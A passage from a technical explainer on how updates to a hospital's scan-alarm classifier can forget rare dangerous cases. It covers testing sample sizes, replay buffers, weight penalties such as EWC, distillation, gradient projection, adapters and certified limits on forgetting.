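A different calculation applies when the question is whether the update made things worse. Say the old software catches 95% of dangerous scans and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 90%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and a 5% risk of a false finding if nothing has changed. If it tests the two versions on different patients, the number needed for each is

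n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

That makes about 860 dangerous scans, and it would take about 860,000 ordinary scans to find them. A hospital would need this many if it compared the updated model's results on this year's patients with the old version's results on last year's.

Running both versions on the same scans requires far fewer dangerous scans. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, uses only the scans on which the versions disagree, because those that both catch or both miss don't show which is better. The number needed therefore depends on how often they disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for this rate. The minimum here is 5% of dangerous scans, which occurs if the update misses some that the old version caught but catches no new ones. If the two versions' errors are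 independent, the rate is 14%. With the paper's formula, the hospital needs 113 dangerous scans at 5% disagreement, about 227 at 8%, and 427 at 14%. Even at 14%, pairing halves the number it has to find.

A handful of cases is enough to expose a disaster. In the earlier invented example, the alarm went from catching nine of ten dangerous scans to catching three. If the three were among the original nine, the update lost six and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, six losses in a row would happen only once in 64 tries. (For small and moderate samples, *TRIAGE* notes, statisticians often prefer a variant of McNemar's test called mid-p.)

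But ten cases are too few to show that an update is safe, and "no significant difference" is a poor reason to install it, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. The hospital should instead estimate the largest share of cases the update could plausibly have lost. If the old software caught 300 of the test cases and the updated version still catches all 300, the hospital can be 95% confident that the update loses fewer than 1% of the cases the old version caught. If the old version catches 95% of dangerous scans, the hospital needs about 316 of them to have 300 that it caught.

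The more critical cases a hospital tests, the more likely a harmless update is to fail one by chance. With twenty cases, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, that chance can be as high as 64%. Worst-case forgetting has the same weakness because it reports only the largest drop, which may be due to chance. If a case has only 20 examples, one newly misread scan lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. A bad result on a case with so few examples is a reason to find more before deciding whether to accept the update.

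### Confidence measures

Each right-or-wrong result carries little information, so researchers have also measured the model's confidence. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures computed from the probabilities that a classifier gives to each possible answer. In its example, two models choose among four classes and both get an image wrong. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.48 and its own wrong choice 0.49. The second gives the right class 0.05 and its wrong choice 0.70. Both have an accuracy of zero, although the first came much closer to keeping the right answer.

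Their confusion margin captures this difference:

confusion margin = 1 + probability of the right class − highest probability given to any class

It is 0.99 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. Three other measures use the position of the right class in the model's ranking. The last two measures are the probability the model gives the right class and a logarithmic version of that probability.

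The measures were tested on a network that learned 100 classes of small photographs in five batches of 20. When accuracy on a class was exactly 0%, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, so some classes were much closer to recovery than others. The ranking measures also stayed informative, but the probability of the right class did not, because it was almost always near zero.

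For an alarm, though, the useful warning comes before the software starts missing patients, and the advice for that is nearly the reverse. By its formula, the confusion margin equals 1 for every correct answer, however low the model's confidence, and so do the ranking measures. With only two outputs, alarm or no alarm, the ranking measures are the same as accuracy. The plain probability is more useful here because it can fall while the answers are still correct. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on the dangerous scans, the alarm still sounds on all of them but is close to failing, much like the two-weight model after its seventeenth step.

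Anwar and colleagues used two standard photo collections with no rare or critical classes, so their results don't yet justify relying on a confidence measure to approve an update. But a fall in confidence is a good reason to stop and investigate.

A collapse in accuracy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, as the quickly relearned sums showed and *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) argues. The hospital can check this by lowering the alarm threshold. If the missed scans set off the alarm again without many new false alarms, the update mostly shifted the scores.

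### What a clean test can miss

The most serious gap is a critical case that nobody listed, because protecting and testing the listed cases may reveal little about the others. When Cho and colleagues trained a language model on a new task while rehearsing one old task, scores on four unrehearsed tasks fell by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.3 points without any rehearsal. Rehearsing four varied tasks prevented the average loss, so a broad list can help with cases it doesn't contain. However, that result comes from language benchmarks, not rare dangers.

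The hospital can catch some losses that aren't on its list by running both versions on many thousands of ordinary, unlabelled scans. Radiologists then read only the scans on which the old version raised the alarm and the updated one did not. Most of these will be false alarms that the update corrected, as the hospital wanted. Any real danger among them is a negative flip and should be added to the list. This comparison won't find dangers that both versions miss.

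When real examples are scarce, an engineer could make synthetic ones by pasting the abnormality into ordinary scans or having a generative model draw new ones. However, the software might then respond to traces of the editing, much as the network in the digit experiment seems to have relied on a faint square. The rule of three also assumes independent examples, so 300 variations on ten patients count as little more than ten cases. If the old software's sensitivity is very different on synthetic and real scans, the synthetic ones are a poor substitute. Even good synthetic scans are safer to use for rejecting an update than for approving it.

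A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Software with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If a team trains fourteen such versions and installs the first one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 51%, though it is lower if the versions tend to miss the same scans. The test also becomes less reliable, more slowly, when engineers study the scans that an update missed and adjust the training until it catches them. They may have fixed the general problem or only those scans, and they can no longer use the old test to find out which.

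The usual protection is to keep two test sets, one for development and one held back for the version the hospital intends to install. This takes few extra scans when the cases are common, but the team needs about 1,000 new scans to replace each dangerous one it uses up.

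## Keeping old cases in the training data

An update can make the model stop flagging dangerous scans because such scans make up too little of its training data. The obvious remedy is to put more of them back in. Replay, also called rehearsal, does this by mixing stored old examples into the new training data. The store, or replay buffer, usually holds only a small part of the archive, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

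### What replay changes in a training step

With replay, the computer minimises a weighted sum of two average errors:

training error = α × error on the replay buffer + (1 − α) × error on the new data

Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, note that researchers typically set α to 1/2. Each batch follows the same proportions. If a batch has 32 scans, the computer draws 16 from the buffer and 16 from the new data, averages their gradients and takes one step. The dangerous scans then make up

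share of each batch = α × s + (1 − α) × p

where s is their share of the buffer and p their share of the new data. This figure takes the place of p in the first-order rule, so raising s strengthens the only protection that the rare case's own examples provide.

The two-weight model shows how much difference the share makes:

| Rare input's share of each batch | Lowest output for the rare input | Alarm on rare input |
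|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.40 | off for about 1,800 steps |
| 4% | 0.49 | off for about 20 steps |
| 5% | 0.51 | always on |
| 25% | 0.70 | always on |
| 50% | 0.83 | always on |

A real network will have a different threshold, which this table can't provide. But the rare input doesn't need to dominate training. If half of each batch comes from a buffer of 1,000 examples, about 100 dangerous scans in the buffer are enough to make up 5% of the batch on average.

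### Why random filling fails

The standard way to fill a buffer is reservoir sampling. The buffer stores every example until it is full. After that, the n-th example is stored with probability m/n, where m is the size of the buffer. If it is stored, it replaces a randomly chosen example. Every example seen so far therefore always has the same chance of being in the buffer. The method is popular partly because it requires no knowledge of what the stream contains.

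This equal treatment leaves few rare cases in the buffer. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, point out that the buffer reflects the imbalance of the stream. A buffer of 1,000 scans holds on average one that shows the dangerous condition, and has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of holding none. Even a buffer of 3,000 would hold none about 5% of the time.

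Even a lucky draw that includes one dangerous scan among 1,000 barely helps, because s then equals p and the formula above gives a share of 0.1% whatever α is. The hospital would store and replay old scans without giving the rare case any more weight than before.

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, saw this happen with handwritten digits. When some tasks had far fewer examples than others, keeping a random selection of examples led to very low accuracy on the small tasks. They instead favored examples whose gradients point in different directions, which improved accuracy by up to 15%.

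### Giving each class its own places

A simpler fix is to divide the buffer by class. Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, do this with a small change to reservoir sampling. They call a class full once it has, at any time, been the largest in the buffer. When the buffer has no room left, a new example is treated according to its class:

- If its class is not full, the example always enters, and overwrites a random example from the largest class.
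- If its class is full, the example can only replace another of the same class. It does so with probability (number of that class stored) / (number of that class seen so far).

They prove that if the buffer has m places and the stream has k classes, the buffer keeps every example of any class that has fewer than m/k examples. In their illustration, a buffer with 1,000 places received examples of five digits. It kept every example of the two digits that had fewer than 200 each, one of which had only 51.

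Suppose the hospital's archive holds 20,000 old scans, 20 of which show the condition. With two classes, alarm and no alarm, a buffer of 1,000 scans would keep all 20 rather than just one, but they would still make up only 2% of the buffer and about 1% of each batch. Chrysakis and Moens therefore also change how the computer draws from the buffer, making each example's chance of being drawn inversely proportional to the number stored from its class. Half of the replayed scans, or about a quarter of each batch, would then show the condition.

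They tested the method on streams in which the classes arrived one at a time and the largest had up to 100 times as many examples as the smallest. The test sets were balanced, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. On CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 1,000 examples, the network reached 54.2% accuracy with random filling. Weighting the replay towards rare classes raised that only to 56.7%, because random filling had already thrown away most of the rare examples. Class-balanced filling gave 74.4% without any weighting. It helped less when the buffer was larger. On small pictures of clothing, its advantage fell from about 13 points with a buffer of 100 examples to 2 points with 5,000.

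This is good evidence for balancing the buffer. However, an imbalance of 100 to 1 is milder than the hospital's 999 to 1, and the results are averages over all classes.

Balancing could also give radiologists more false alarms. If dangerous scans make up a quarter of each batch but occur in only one in a thousand patients, the network trains on odds of 1 to 3 when the true odds are 1 to 999. A network that learned these proportions would overstate the odds of danger about 333-fold and might sound the alarm constantly at the old threshold. The hospital should reset the threshold using scans in their normal proportions.

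A worse problem is that nearly all the replayed dangerous scans come from the old scanners. In a batch of 32, about eight scans would be old and dangerous, eight old and ordinary, and 16 new and almost certainly ordinary. Half the images with the old contrast and grain would be dangerous, but almost none with the new look would be. The network could reduce its training error by treating the new look as a sign of safety. It would then keep flagging danger in images from machines the hospital no longer owns but stop flagging it in images from the machines in use. To avoid this, engineers could make dangerous scans as large a share of the new images as they are of the old ones, or adjust old dangerous scans to look like new ones.

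### Reserving places for critical cases

Class-balanced filling is often too coarse. *D-CBRS* (2022) criticizes it for treating every example of a class as equally informative. In the hospital, this matters most among the ordinary scans. The 20 dangerous scans leave 980 places for randomly chosen ordinary ones. A harmless shadow that looks like the condition and appears once in 1,000 scans would get about one place, so the model could start raising false alarms on it after an update.

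The list of critical cases that the hospital drew up for testing is a better basis for dividing the buffer. The hospital could reserve a minimum number of places for each entry, including each variant of the condition and each harmless look-alike, and let ordinary scans compete for the rest. (An agent that learns by trial and error could reserve places for dangerous states in the same way.) Chrysakis and Moens say that an equal split reflects a belief that all classes are equally hard and equally important, and that their method is easy to extend for anyone who knows that some classes are harder or more important. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* describes a way to fill the buffer that moves it towards a chosen mix of classes.

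These methods make it easy to reserve places, but neither paper tests whether reserved places protect a critical case that makes up 0.1% of the data. The argument for reserving places is based on calculating what share of the training data each case gets.

### Choosing examples by coverage

Within each class, the hospital still has to choose which scans to keep. One approach is to pick a set in which every candidate has a close match. Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*, compare images using a separate network that was trained beforehand and never changes. Each image becomes a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. For each class, the method then looks for the set of stored images that maximises

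coverage = sum over all candidates of the highest (weight × similarity) to any stored image

The weight is lower for images that have many near-duplicates, and also for images that have hardly any neighbours.

They tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The stream was imbalanced, the buffer held only 100 images, and the network had to choose among only five classes at a time. Filling the buffer at random gave 44.7% accuracy. Giving each class an equal share of the buffer and picking at random within it gave 52.9%, and the full method gave 54.9%. Selecting for coverage without dividing the buffer by class gave only 46.3%. So about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over random filling came from class balance, and selecting for coverage added the other two points.

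Two parts of the method could keep rare dangerous cases out of the buffer. First, it gives isolated images less weight, which makes it less likely to keep scans showing an unusual form of the condition. Leaving out that weighting did no harm on the imbalanced stream, where accuracy was 55.1%. Second, new images first go through a temporary pool of 200, which keeps a random selection once more than 200 have arrived. If the hospital's 10,000 scans went through such a pool, there would be about an 82% chance that it contained no dangerous scans for the method to select. Dangerous scans should therefore go directly into the buffer once a radiologist confirms them.

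### Equal places, unequal forgetting

Even if every class has the same number of stored examples, a network may remember some classes far better than others. Tamajo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Their networks learned the classes in successive rounds, each adding 10%, 20% or 50% of all the classes. The buffer kept 8%, 20% or 40% of the images from each old class, and replayed images filled half of each batch. The researchers varied the order of the classes and the random starting conditions, and sampled 1,200 rounds of training.

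They measured the forgetting of a class as the fraction of its original accuracy that it had lost:

forgetting = (accuracy when first learned − accuracy now) / accuracy when first learned

The mean gap between the most and the least forgotten class ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. With a gap of 0.6, for example, one class might lose 10% of its accuracy while another loses 70%. The gap was wider after the third round than after the second, and wider on Tiny-ImageNet. In 12% of rounds, the least forgotten class improved slightly.

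Comparing the largest and smallest values among many classes exaggerates the difference, because chance affects both extremes. Tamajo and colleagues also compared the more forgotten half of the classes with the less forgotten half, and the average gap was still 0.25 to 0.28.

To explain the differences, they asked what pushes up the error on an old class, measured on all of its original images. For a gradient v that contributes to a training step, they define

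interference with class c = −(v · g_c) / (length of g_c)

where g_c is the gradient of the error on the full original data for that class. A positive value means that the contribution raises the class's error. They add this up over training for three sources, using only the weights of the last layer to save computing:

- The self-induced coefficient measures the harm done by the class's own stored images, whose gradient differs from that of the full set they came from.
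- The cross-class coefficient measures the same mismatch in all the other old classes.
- The new-dataset coefficient measures the harm done by the new classes, in the weights that compute the old class's score.

They then ranked the old classes by each coefficient and compared the ranking with how much each class was forgotten. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Predictor | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
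|---|---|---|
| Self-induced | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| New-dataset | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Cross-class | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three together | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The self-induced coefficient predicts forgetting best. The gaps are also unlikely to be mostly chance, because the coefficients come from training yet strongly predict forgetting on separate test images. The self-induced coefficient accounts for most of what the new-dataset coefficient predicts, and the researchers found a likely reason. They repeated some rounds with the same buffer and starting weights but different new classes. When the new classes interfered more with an old class, that class's stored images also tended to become a worse substitute for its full set, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 across the repeats.

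The classes in this study were equally frequent, so rarity does not explain why some were forgotten more than others. The study also concerns new classes, whereas the hospital has new scanners. But it does show that a fair share of the buffer does not guarantee that a class is safe from forgetting. Tamajo and colleagues suspect that a class with a varied appearance is harder to represent with a few images. If so, a danger that takes several forms would need more places in the buffer than one that always looks the same.

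The coefficients would be useful as a warning, since values from early in training predicted the ranking almost as well as values from the whole round. But the best coefficient requires gradients on the full original data, and a hospital that still has those data could train on them instead.

### A few scans shown many times

The self-induced coefficient points to a weakness of any small buffer. A network can memorize the stored images, which then produce almost no gradient even as the error on other images of the same kind rises. Tamajo and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of overfitting in replay.

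If the hospital puts eight dangerous scans in each batch of 32, one pass through its 10,000 new scans takes 625 batches and shows the network dangerous scans 5,000 times. If the buffer holds 20 of them, the network sees each one about 250 times. It will learn to flag those 20, but there is a high risk that it will miss other patients with the condition.

Results on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few, suggest that having few examples of a class is a problem even without forgetting. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that use no replay. These methods freeze a large pretrained network and train only a final layer. A formula computes that layer from running totals over all the data seen so far, so earlier examples count as much as recent ones. On CIFAR-100,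 one such method correctly classified 95.4% of images in the five most common classes but only 12.5% in the five rarest.

Tran and colleagues then created extra examples for the rare classes by blending pairs of real ones, using the network's internal representation of each image. The table gives accuracy before and after they added these examples.

| Dataset | Five commonest classes | Five rarest classes |
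|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% → 95.3% | 12.5% → 38.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 83.4% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 47.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.0% → 94.0% | 13.3% → 52.7% |

The gains are large, with little loss on the common classes. But the model still misses about half or more of the images in its rarest classes, so it isn't fit to run an alarm. The starting point was also weak. Before blending, the method in the table reached 48.8% overall on CIFAR-100, while a much simpler method in the same comparison reached 80.4%.

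*PANDA* (Raghavan, He and Zhu, 2025) creates extra examples of rare objects by pasting their distinguishing parts into existing pictures of common ones. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a 100-to-1 imbalance between classes, this raised a weaker method's average accuracy from 73.3% to 81.3%, but a stronger method's only from 91.7% to 92.1%. This editing probably works better on photographs of animals and vehicles than on scans.

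### When the hospital may not keep old scans

Replay requires keeping old data. Sakai and Hotta (2026), in *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning*, note that privacy or legal restrictions may forbid keeping raw data indefinitely in fields such as healthcare. The conflict is sharpest for rare cases. A buffer that protects them well from being forgotten keeps every affected patient's scan for as long as the model is in service, and a patient with an unusual condition may be easier to identify.

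Some methods store less by keeping summaries, such as the mean and variance of each class in the network's internal representation, or running totals like those Tran and colleagues use. Sakai and Hotta instead give the gradients of common classes less weight during training and discourage sudden changes in gradient direction. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and classes arrived from most common to rarest, their additions raised accuracy from 30.0% to 35.0%. The test set was balanced, so this is a real improvement, but the network still misclassified about two in three images.

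Another possibility is generated replay. The hospital would train a generative model on its old scans, delete them, and use the model's synthetic scans in later updates. The generator may seldom produce the rare condition, because only one in 1,000 of its training scans shows it. Engineers could request scans of the condition specifically, but the generator would have learned its appearance from the same 20 patients. With so few examples, it might also reproduce one patient's scan almost exactly, which would defeat the purpose of deleting the original.

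### Retraining on everything

Full retraining is replay with a buffer that holds the whole archive. Tamajo and colleagues treat training on all the data collected so far as the ideal that replay approximates. Full retraining avoids having to choose which scans to keep and judge how well they represent the rest. It also uses every confirmed case, which reduces the overfitting that comes from repeating a few.

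Dangerous cases are still rare when a model is retrained from scratch on all the data. The hospital's archive and its new scans together would contain about 30 dangerous examples in 30,000, still 0.1%. If the two-weight model starts from zero weights and the rare input makes up 0.1% of its training data, it takes about 11,600 steps to sound the alarm on that input. At 5%, it takes about 240. An engineer who retrains from scratch and stops when the average error levels off could therefore install a model that never learned to detect the dangerous cases. Full retraining needs the same extra weight for critical cases as replay does, and the same precautions against false alarms and against the model treating the look of the new scanners' images as a sign of safety.

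The compute required depends mostly on the size of the archive and the number of updates. If equal amounts of data arrive each month and the hospital retrains on everything each time, twelve monthly updates process 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months' worth of data per pass. Updating on new data alone would process 12, so full retraining processes 6.5 times as much. Over 60 months, it processes about 30 times as much. Training from scratch also usually needs more passes.

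For a hospital with 30,000 scans and an update every year or so, that probably matters much less than one missed patient, so full retraining with extra weight on the critical cases should be the default. Replay makes more sense when the archive is enormous or updates are frequent. It may also be the only option when the original data are unavailable. For example, a hospital that bought its software from a vendor may never have had the scans used to train it.

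## Limiting which weights an update may change

A hospital that can't replay its vendor's original scans because it never had them can still restrict how an update changes the weights, so that training on new scans damages the alarm less. Every method of this kind needs a measure of damage, and one that averages over all the old data barely reflects damage to the rare case.

### Penalising changes to important weights

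The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After training on the old data, the computer works out an importance F_i for each weight. During the update it then minimises

error on new data + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F_i × (w_i − old w_i)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. They tested it on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different way. With equally stiff springs on all weights, the network forgot less but could not learn the second task properly. With stiffness set by importance, it managed both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of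 test in a paper that is also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They too found much less forgetting than with plain training, and slightly poorer learning of new tasks.

EWC measures a weight's importance by its Fisher information. For each old example, it calculates how fast the logarithm of the probability of an answer changes as the weight changes, then squares that rate and averages the squares over the old data. Near a good solution, this average equals the curvature of the old error along that weight. EWC therefore uses the earlier curvature formula with only the diagonal entries of H.

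The average is the problem for rare cases. If a case makes up a share p of the old data, then

F_i = (1 − p) × F_i on common cases + p × F_i on the rare case

A weight that only the dangerous condition depends on gets 0.001 of the importance it would have if every scan depended on it.

In the two-weight model, the importance of a weight is the average of its squared input. This is 1 for w1, whose feature is 1 in every input, and 0.001 for w2, whose feature is 1 only in the rare input. Repeating the earlier update on the common input alone, with λ = 1, moves the weights to (−0.3, 1). The rare output is then 0.7 and the alarm still works, but only because the common output has stopped halfway to its target. Weakening the penalty lets the common output get closer to −0.6, but the alarm fails once λ is 0.2 or lower, so no value of λ gets both outputs right.

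The penalty had no effect on w2 here because the new data did not pull on it. Suppose a later update pulls w2 towards 0 as strongly as this one pulled w1 towards −0.6. At λ = 1, w2 falls from 1 to about 0.001, and the output for the rare case drops to −0.3. Keeping the alarm on would require λ above 4,000, which would almost stop w1 from changing.

### Measuring importance on the critical cases

The hospital could instead compute importance on its critical cases alone. In the two-weight model, both weights then have an importance of 1, and a λ just above 4 is enough to withstand the later pull on w2. In a larger network, weights that only ordinary scans use would have near-zero importance and could adapt freely to the new scanners. The vendor could also do the calculation and send the hospital one number per weight, without sharing any patient's scan.

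However, this doesn't improve the first update. With λ = 1, the weights still end at (−0.3, 1). Separate penalties on each weight can't represent that w1 may safely fall if w2 rises by the same amount. The full curvature table for the rare input can represent this, because its penalty is (λ/2) × (w1 + w2 − 1)², which is zero at (−0.6, 1.6). But for a network with a million weights, the full table has a trillion entries.

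Another weakness is that a case the model handles confidently adds little to the weights' importance. For a classifier with two answers, an example's contribution is proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to an alarm. This factor is 0.24 at q = 0.6 and about 0.001 at q = 0.999. Among the hospital's critical cases, the borderline ones would therefore determine nearly all the importances, and a variant that the software now recognises with near certainty would get little protection.

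Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related fault in their own method. They trained a network to play the video game Breakout, then added random noise to its weights. Noise only in directions that should not affect the output, according to the Fisher information, was as harmful as noise that was smaller along the important weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

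### Copying the old model's outputs

Distillation penalises changes in a model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move. The computer runs the old model on a set of inputs, records the probabilities it gives to each answer, and adds a term to the training error:

distillation error = − sum over answers of (old probability × logarithm of new probability)

It usually softens both sets of probabilities first, by dividing the model's scores by a number greater than 1, called the temperature. If the score for "no alarm" is 6 higher than the score for "alarm", the probability of an alarm is 0.2%. A temperature of 2 raises it to 4.7%, so the new model also has to match the small probabilities the old one gives to unlikely answers.

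*No Forgetting Learning* (Vahedifar and Zhang, 2025) uses distillation without storing old examples. When a new task arrives, the method first trains only a new output layer, then freezes that layer and adjusts the rest of the network, and finally trains everything together. In the last two stages, distillation keeps the old task's outputs close to those of the old model. The method compares the two models only on inputs from the new task, so it doesn't guarantee that the network won't forget.

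That causes two problems for the hospital. First, the old software's outputs on images from the new scanners include the mistakes the update is supposed to correct. In the two-weight model, a distillation term on the common input pulls its output back towards 0, and when both terms have equal weight, training again stops at −0.3. Second, distillation only constrains behaviour on the inputs used for it. The ten dangerous scans account for only 0.1% of the distillation error, so the updated software could match the old one on nearly every ordinary scan while disagreeing on all ten.

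Distilling on stored critical cases solves both problems in the small model, where one rare input is enough to bring the weights to (−0.6, 1.6). This is replay with the old model's output in place of the correct label. When the hospital has a confirmed diagnosis, that is the better target, because the old software also missed some dangerous scans. Distillation is more useful for scans that nobody has labelled, and for reducing negative flips, as Yan and colleagues did.

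### Correcting each training step

Gradient projection uses stored cases to decide which way a training step may go. In Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato store some examples from each earlier task and compute a separate gradient for each task at every step. If the new batch's gradient has a negative inner product with any of them, the computer replaces it with the nearest gradient that has no such conflict. With a single stored case c, the replacement is

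corrected gradient = g_B − [(g_B · g_c) / (g_c · g_c)] × g_c

Suppose the two-weight model stores one rare input, and η is 0.1 as before. The rare input starts with no error, so its gradient is zero and the first step is not corrected. That step moves w1 to −0.06 and lowers the rare output to 0.94. After that, the gradients conflict, so the correction halves each step in w1 and adds an equal, opposite step in w2. This keeps the rare output, w1 + w2, at 0.94. Training ends at (−0.6, 1.54), and smaller steps would bring it closer to the ideal (−0.6, 1.6). The common input takes about twice as long to learn as without the correction, but the alarm never comes close to failing.

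Averaged GEM (A-GEM), a version that takes less computation, checks only the average gradient over the stored examples. If the store holds 999 common inputs for each rare one, and the stored common inputs are relabeled with the new correct output of −0.6, the average error falls at almost every step. The first conflict appears when the common output is within 0.001 of its target. By then the rare output is 0.40 and the alarm is off. If the stored common inputs keep their old label of 0, the correction blocks nearly all learning after the first step, and the common output stays at −0.06.

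The hospital should therefore give each entry on the list of critical cases its own constraint. With 20 entries, training requires about 20 extra gradient calculations per step, which is practical for a model of modest size. However, the constraints apply only to the stored scans, so the network can memorise those scans and stop recognising the same condition in other patients, as it can with replay. The constraints are also accurate only for small steps.

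Another form of gradient projection needs no stored examples during the update. The computer first records which combinations of inputs each layer receives from the old data, then allows only weight changes that leave the layer's response to those combinations unchanged. To leave room for learning, engineers usually protect only the combinations that account for most of the old data. In the two-weight model, a rule that covers 99% of the old inputs would fix w1 almost completely and leave w2 free. That is nearly the worst choice, because the weight on the common input can barely adapt and the weight on the feature that identifies the danger has no protection.

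Peng and colleagues found that these methods also only partly prevent new training from changing the weights along the old task's steep directions, because they restrict changes according to the signals that pass forwards through the network but ignore the gradients that pass backwards. Using both to restrict changes reduced forgetting by 8.1% and improved final performance by 5.9% on average, though these too are scores for whole tasks.

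### Adding new weights and freezing the old ones

A more drastic way to protect old weights is to freeze them all and train extra ones on the new material. Progressive Neural Networks add a new branch for each task, while PackNet gives each task its own share of the weights in one network.

A smaller addition is a low-rank adapter. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its table W holds a million weights. The engineer freezes W and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

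weights in use = W + A × B

If A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, together they hold only 16,000 numbers. Switching off the adapter restores the old model exactly. (Vahedifar and Zhang's version gives this up by merging each finished adapter into W, and goes back to a penalty based on Fisher information to limit forgetting.)

These methods guarantee that, with the old weights frozen and the adapter off, the software gives the same output for the same scan as before, provided nobody changes the alarm threshold or the way the software prepares images. But something has to choose the right module for each scan. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a major practical drawback. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for comparing continual learning methods, notes that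 real systems often can't determine which task an input belongs to.

Choosing the right module is easier for the hospital than for most, because the image file can record which scanner produced it. But this doesn't protect many patients, since the old module would handle images from scanners the hospital has removed, and the new module, trained on ten dangerous scans, would handle everyone else's. An adapter can also suppress the alarm, just as any other update can. In the two-weight model, an adapter that lowers w1 by 0.6 gives a rare output of 0.4 whenever the adapter is on.

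Having the system learn which module to use for each scan is riskier still. If it sends 3% of dangerous scans to a module that misses them, the system misses those patients however good the other module is. A separate module for the dangerous condition would not help, because the system would have to recognise the condition to send it the right scans, and that is already what the alarm is meant to do.

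The hospital can run both the frozen old model and the updated one on every scan, and raise an alarm if either flags it. The combined system then catches every dangerous scan that the old model catches, which no weight penalty can guarantee. It also keeps all the old model's false alarms. If those occur on 2% of ordinary scans, radiologists get about 20 of them for each patient with the condition, plus any that the updated model adds. Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly radiologists can dismiss a false alarm.

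### Certified limits on forgetting

Some researchers have tried to prove, before an update begins, that it can't do more than a stated amount of damage. Wołczyk and colleagues give each weight a range of permitted values. Their method, InterContiNet, passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to find the lowest and highest score each answer could receive. If the lowest score for the right answer is higher than the highest score for every other answer, any weights within the ranges classify the example correctly. Later training then can't make the network forget that example as long as the weights stay within their ranges.

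In the two-weight model, each weight can be allowed to move from its old value, 0 for the first and 1 for the second, by up to a fixed amount in either direction. The lowest possible rare output is then 1 minus the sum of the two amounts, so the alarm is safe if that sum is less than 0.5. The largest region that meets this condition lets each weight move by just under 0.25, so the common output can't get below −0.25. The ideal weights (−0.6, 1.6) lie outside the region because separate ranges, like separate springs, can't make how far one weight may fall depend on how far the other rises.

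The certificate's coverage depends on the data and accuracy requirement used to produce it. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Wołczyk and colleagues required it to keep 95% of that, so they could guarantee that accuracy would never fall below about 90.5%. In the hospital example, dangerous scans make up 0.1% of the total, so software allowed to lose 4.8 percentage points of accuracy could miss all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the training examples. The method can't handle batch normalisation, a component of many image networks that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can know in advance how those averages will change.

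Wołczyk and colleagues also compared several methods on tasks like the hospital's problem, where the job stays the same but the inputs change. The table gives average accuracy over five successive tasks.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.6% | 82.8% | 69.2% |
| EWC | 76.9% | 92.1% | 70.3% |
| Distillation on new data | 82.8% | 88.6% | 77.0% |
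| InterContiNet | 77.8% | 92.7% | 69.5% |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.0% | 96.4% | 90.5% |

On the clothing pictures, a penalty that treated every weight as equally important did as well as InterContiNet and slightly better than EWC. On the digits and the photographs, no method came close to training on all the data, which is another reason to prefer full retraining whenever the old data are available.

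Later work has made certificates more flexible. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to generate the weight ranges. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) separates the certificate from the training. Its method searches for the largest region around the old weights in which a chosen requirement holds. Engineers can then train in any way and on any data, as long as they move the weights back to the nearest point in the region whenever the weights leave it.

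A large region can still be the wrong shape for the next update. In one test with digits, a network confined to such a region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a few examples of that task to decide which weights most needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73%. The hospital could do the same with its new scans. Deep networks are harder because the calculated limits get looser with each layer, and the early layers may be effectively frozen. In their experiments with photographs and text, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only the final layer during updates.

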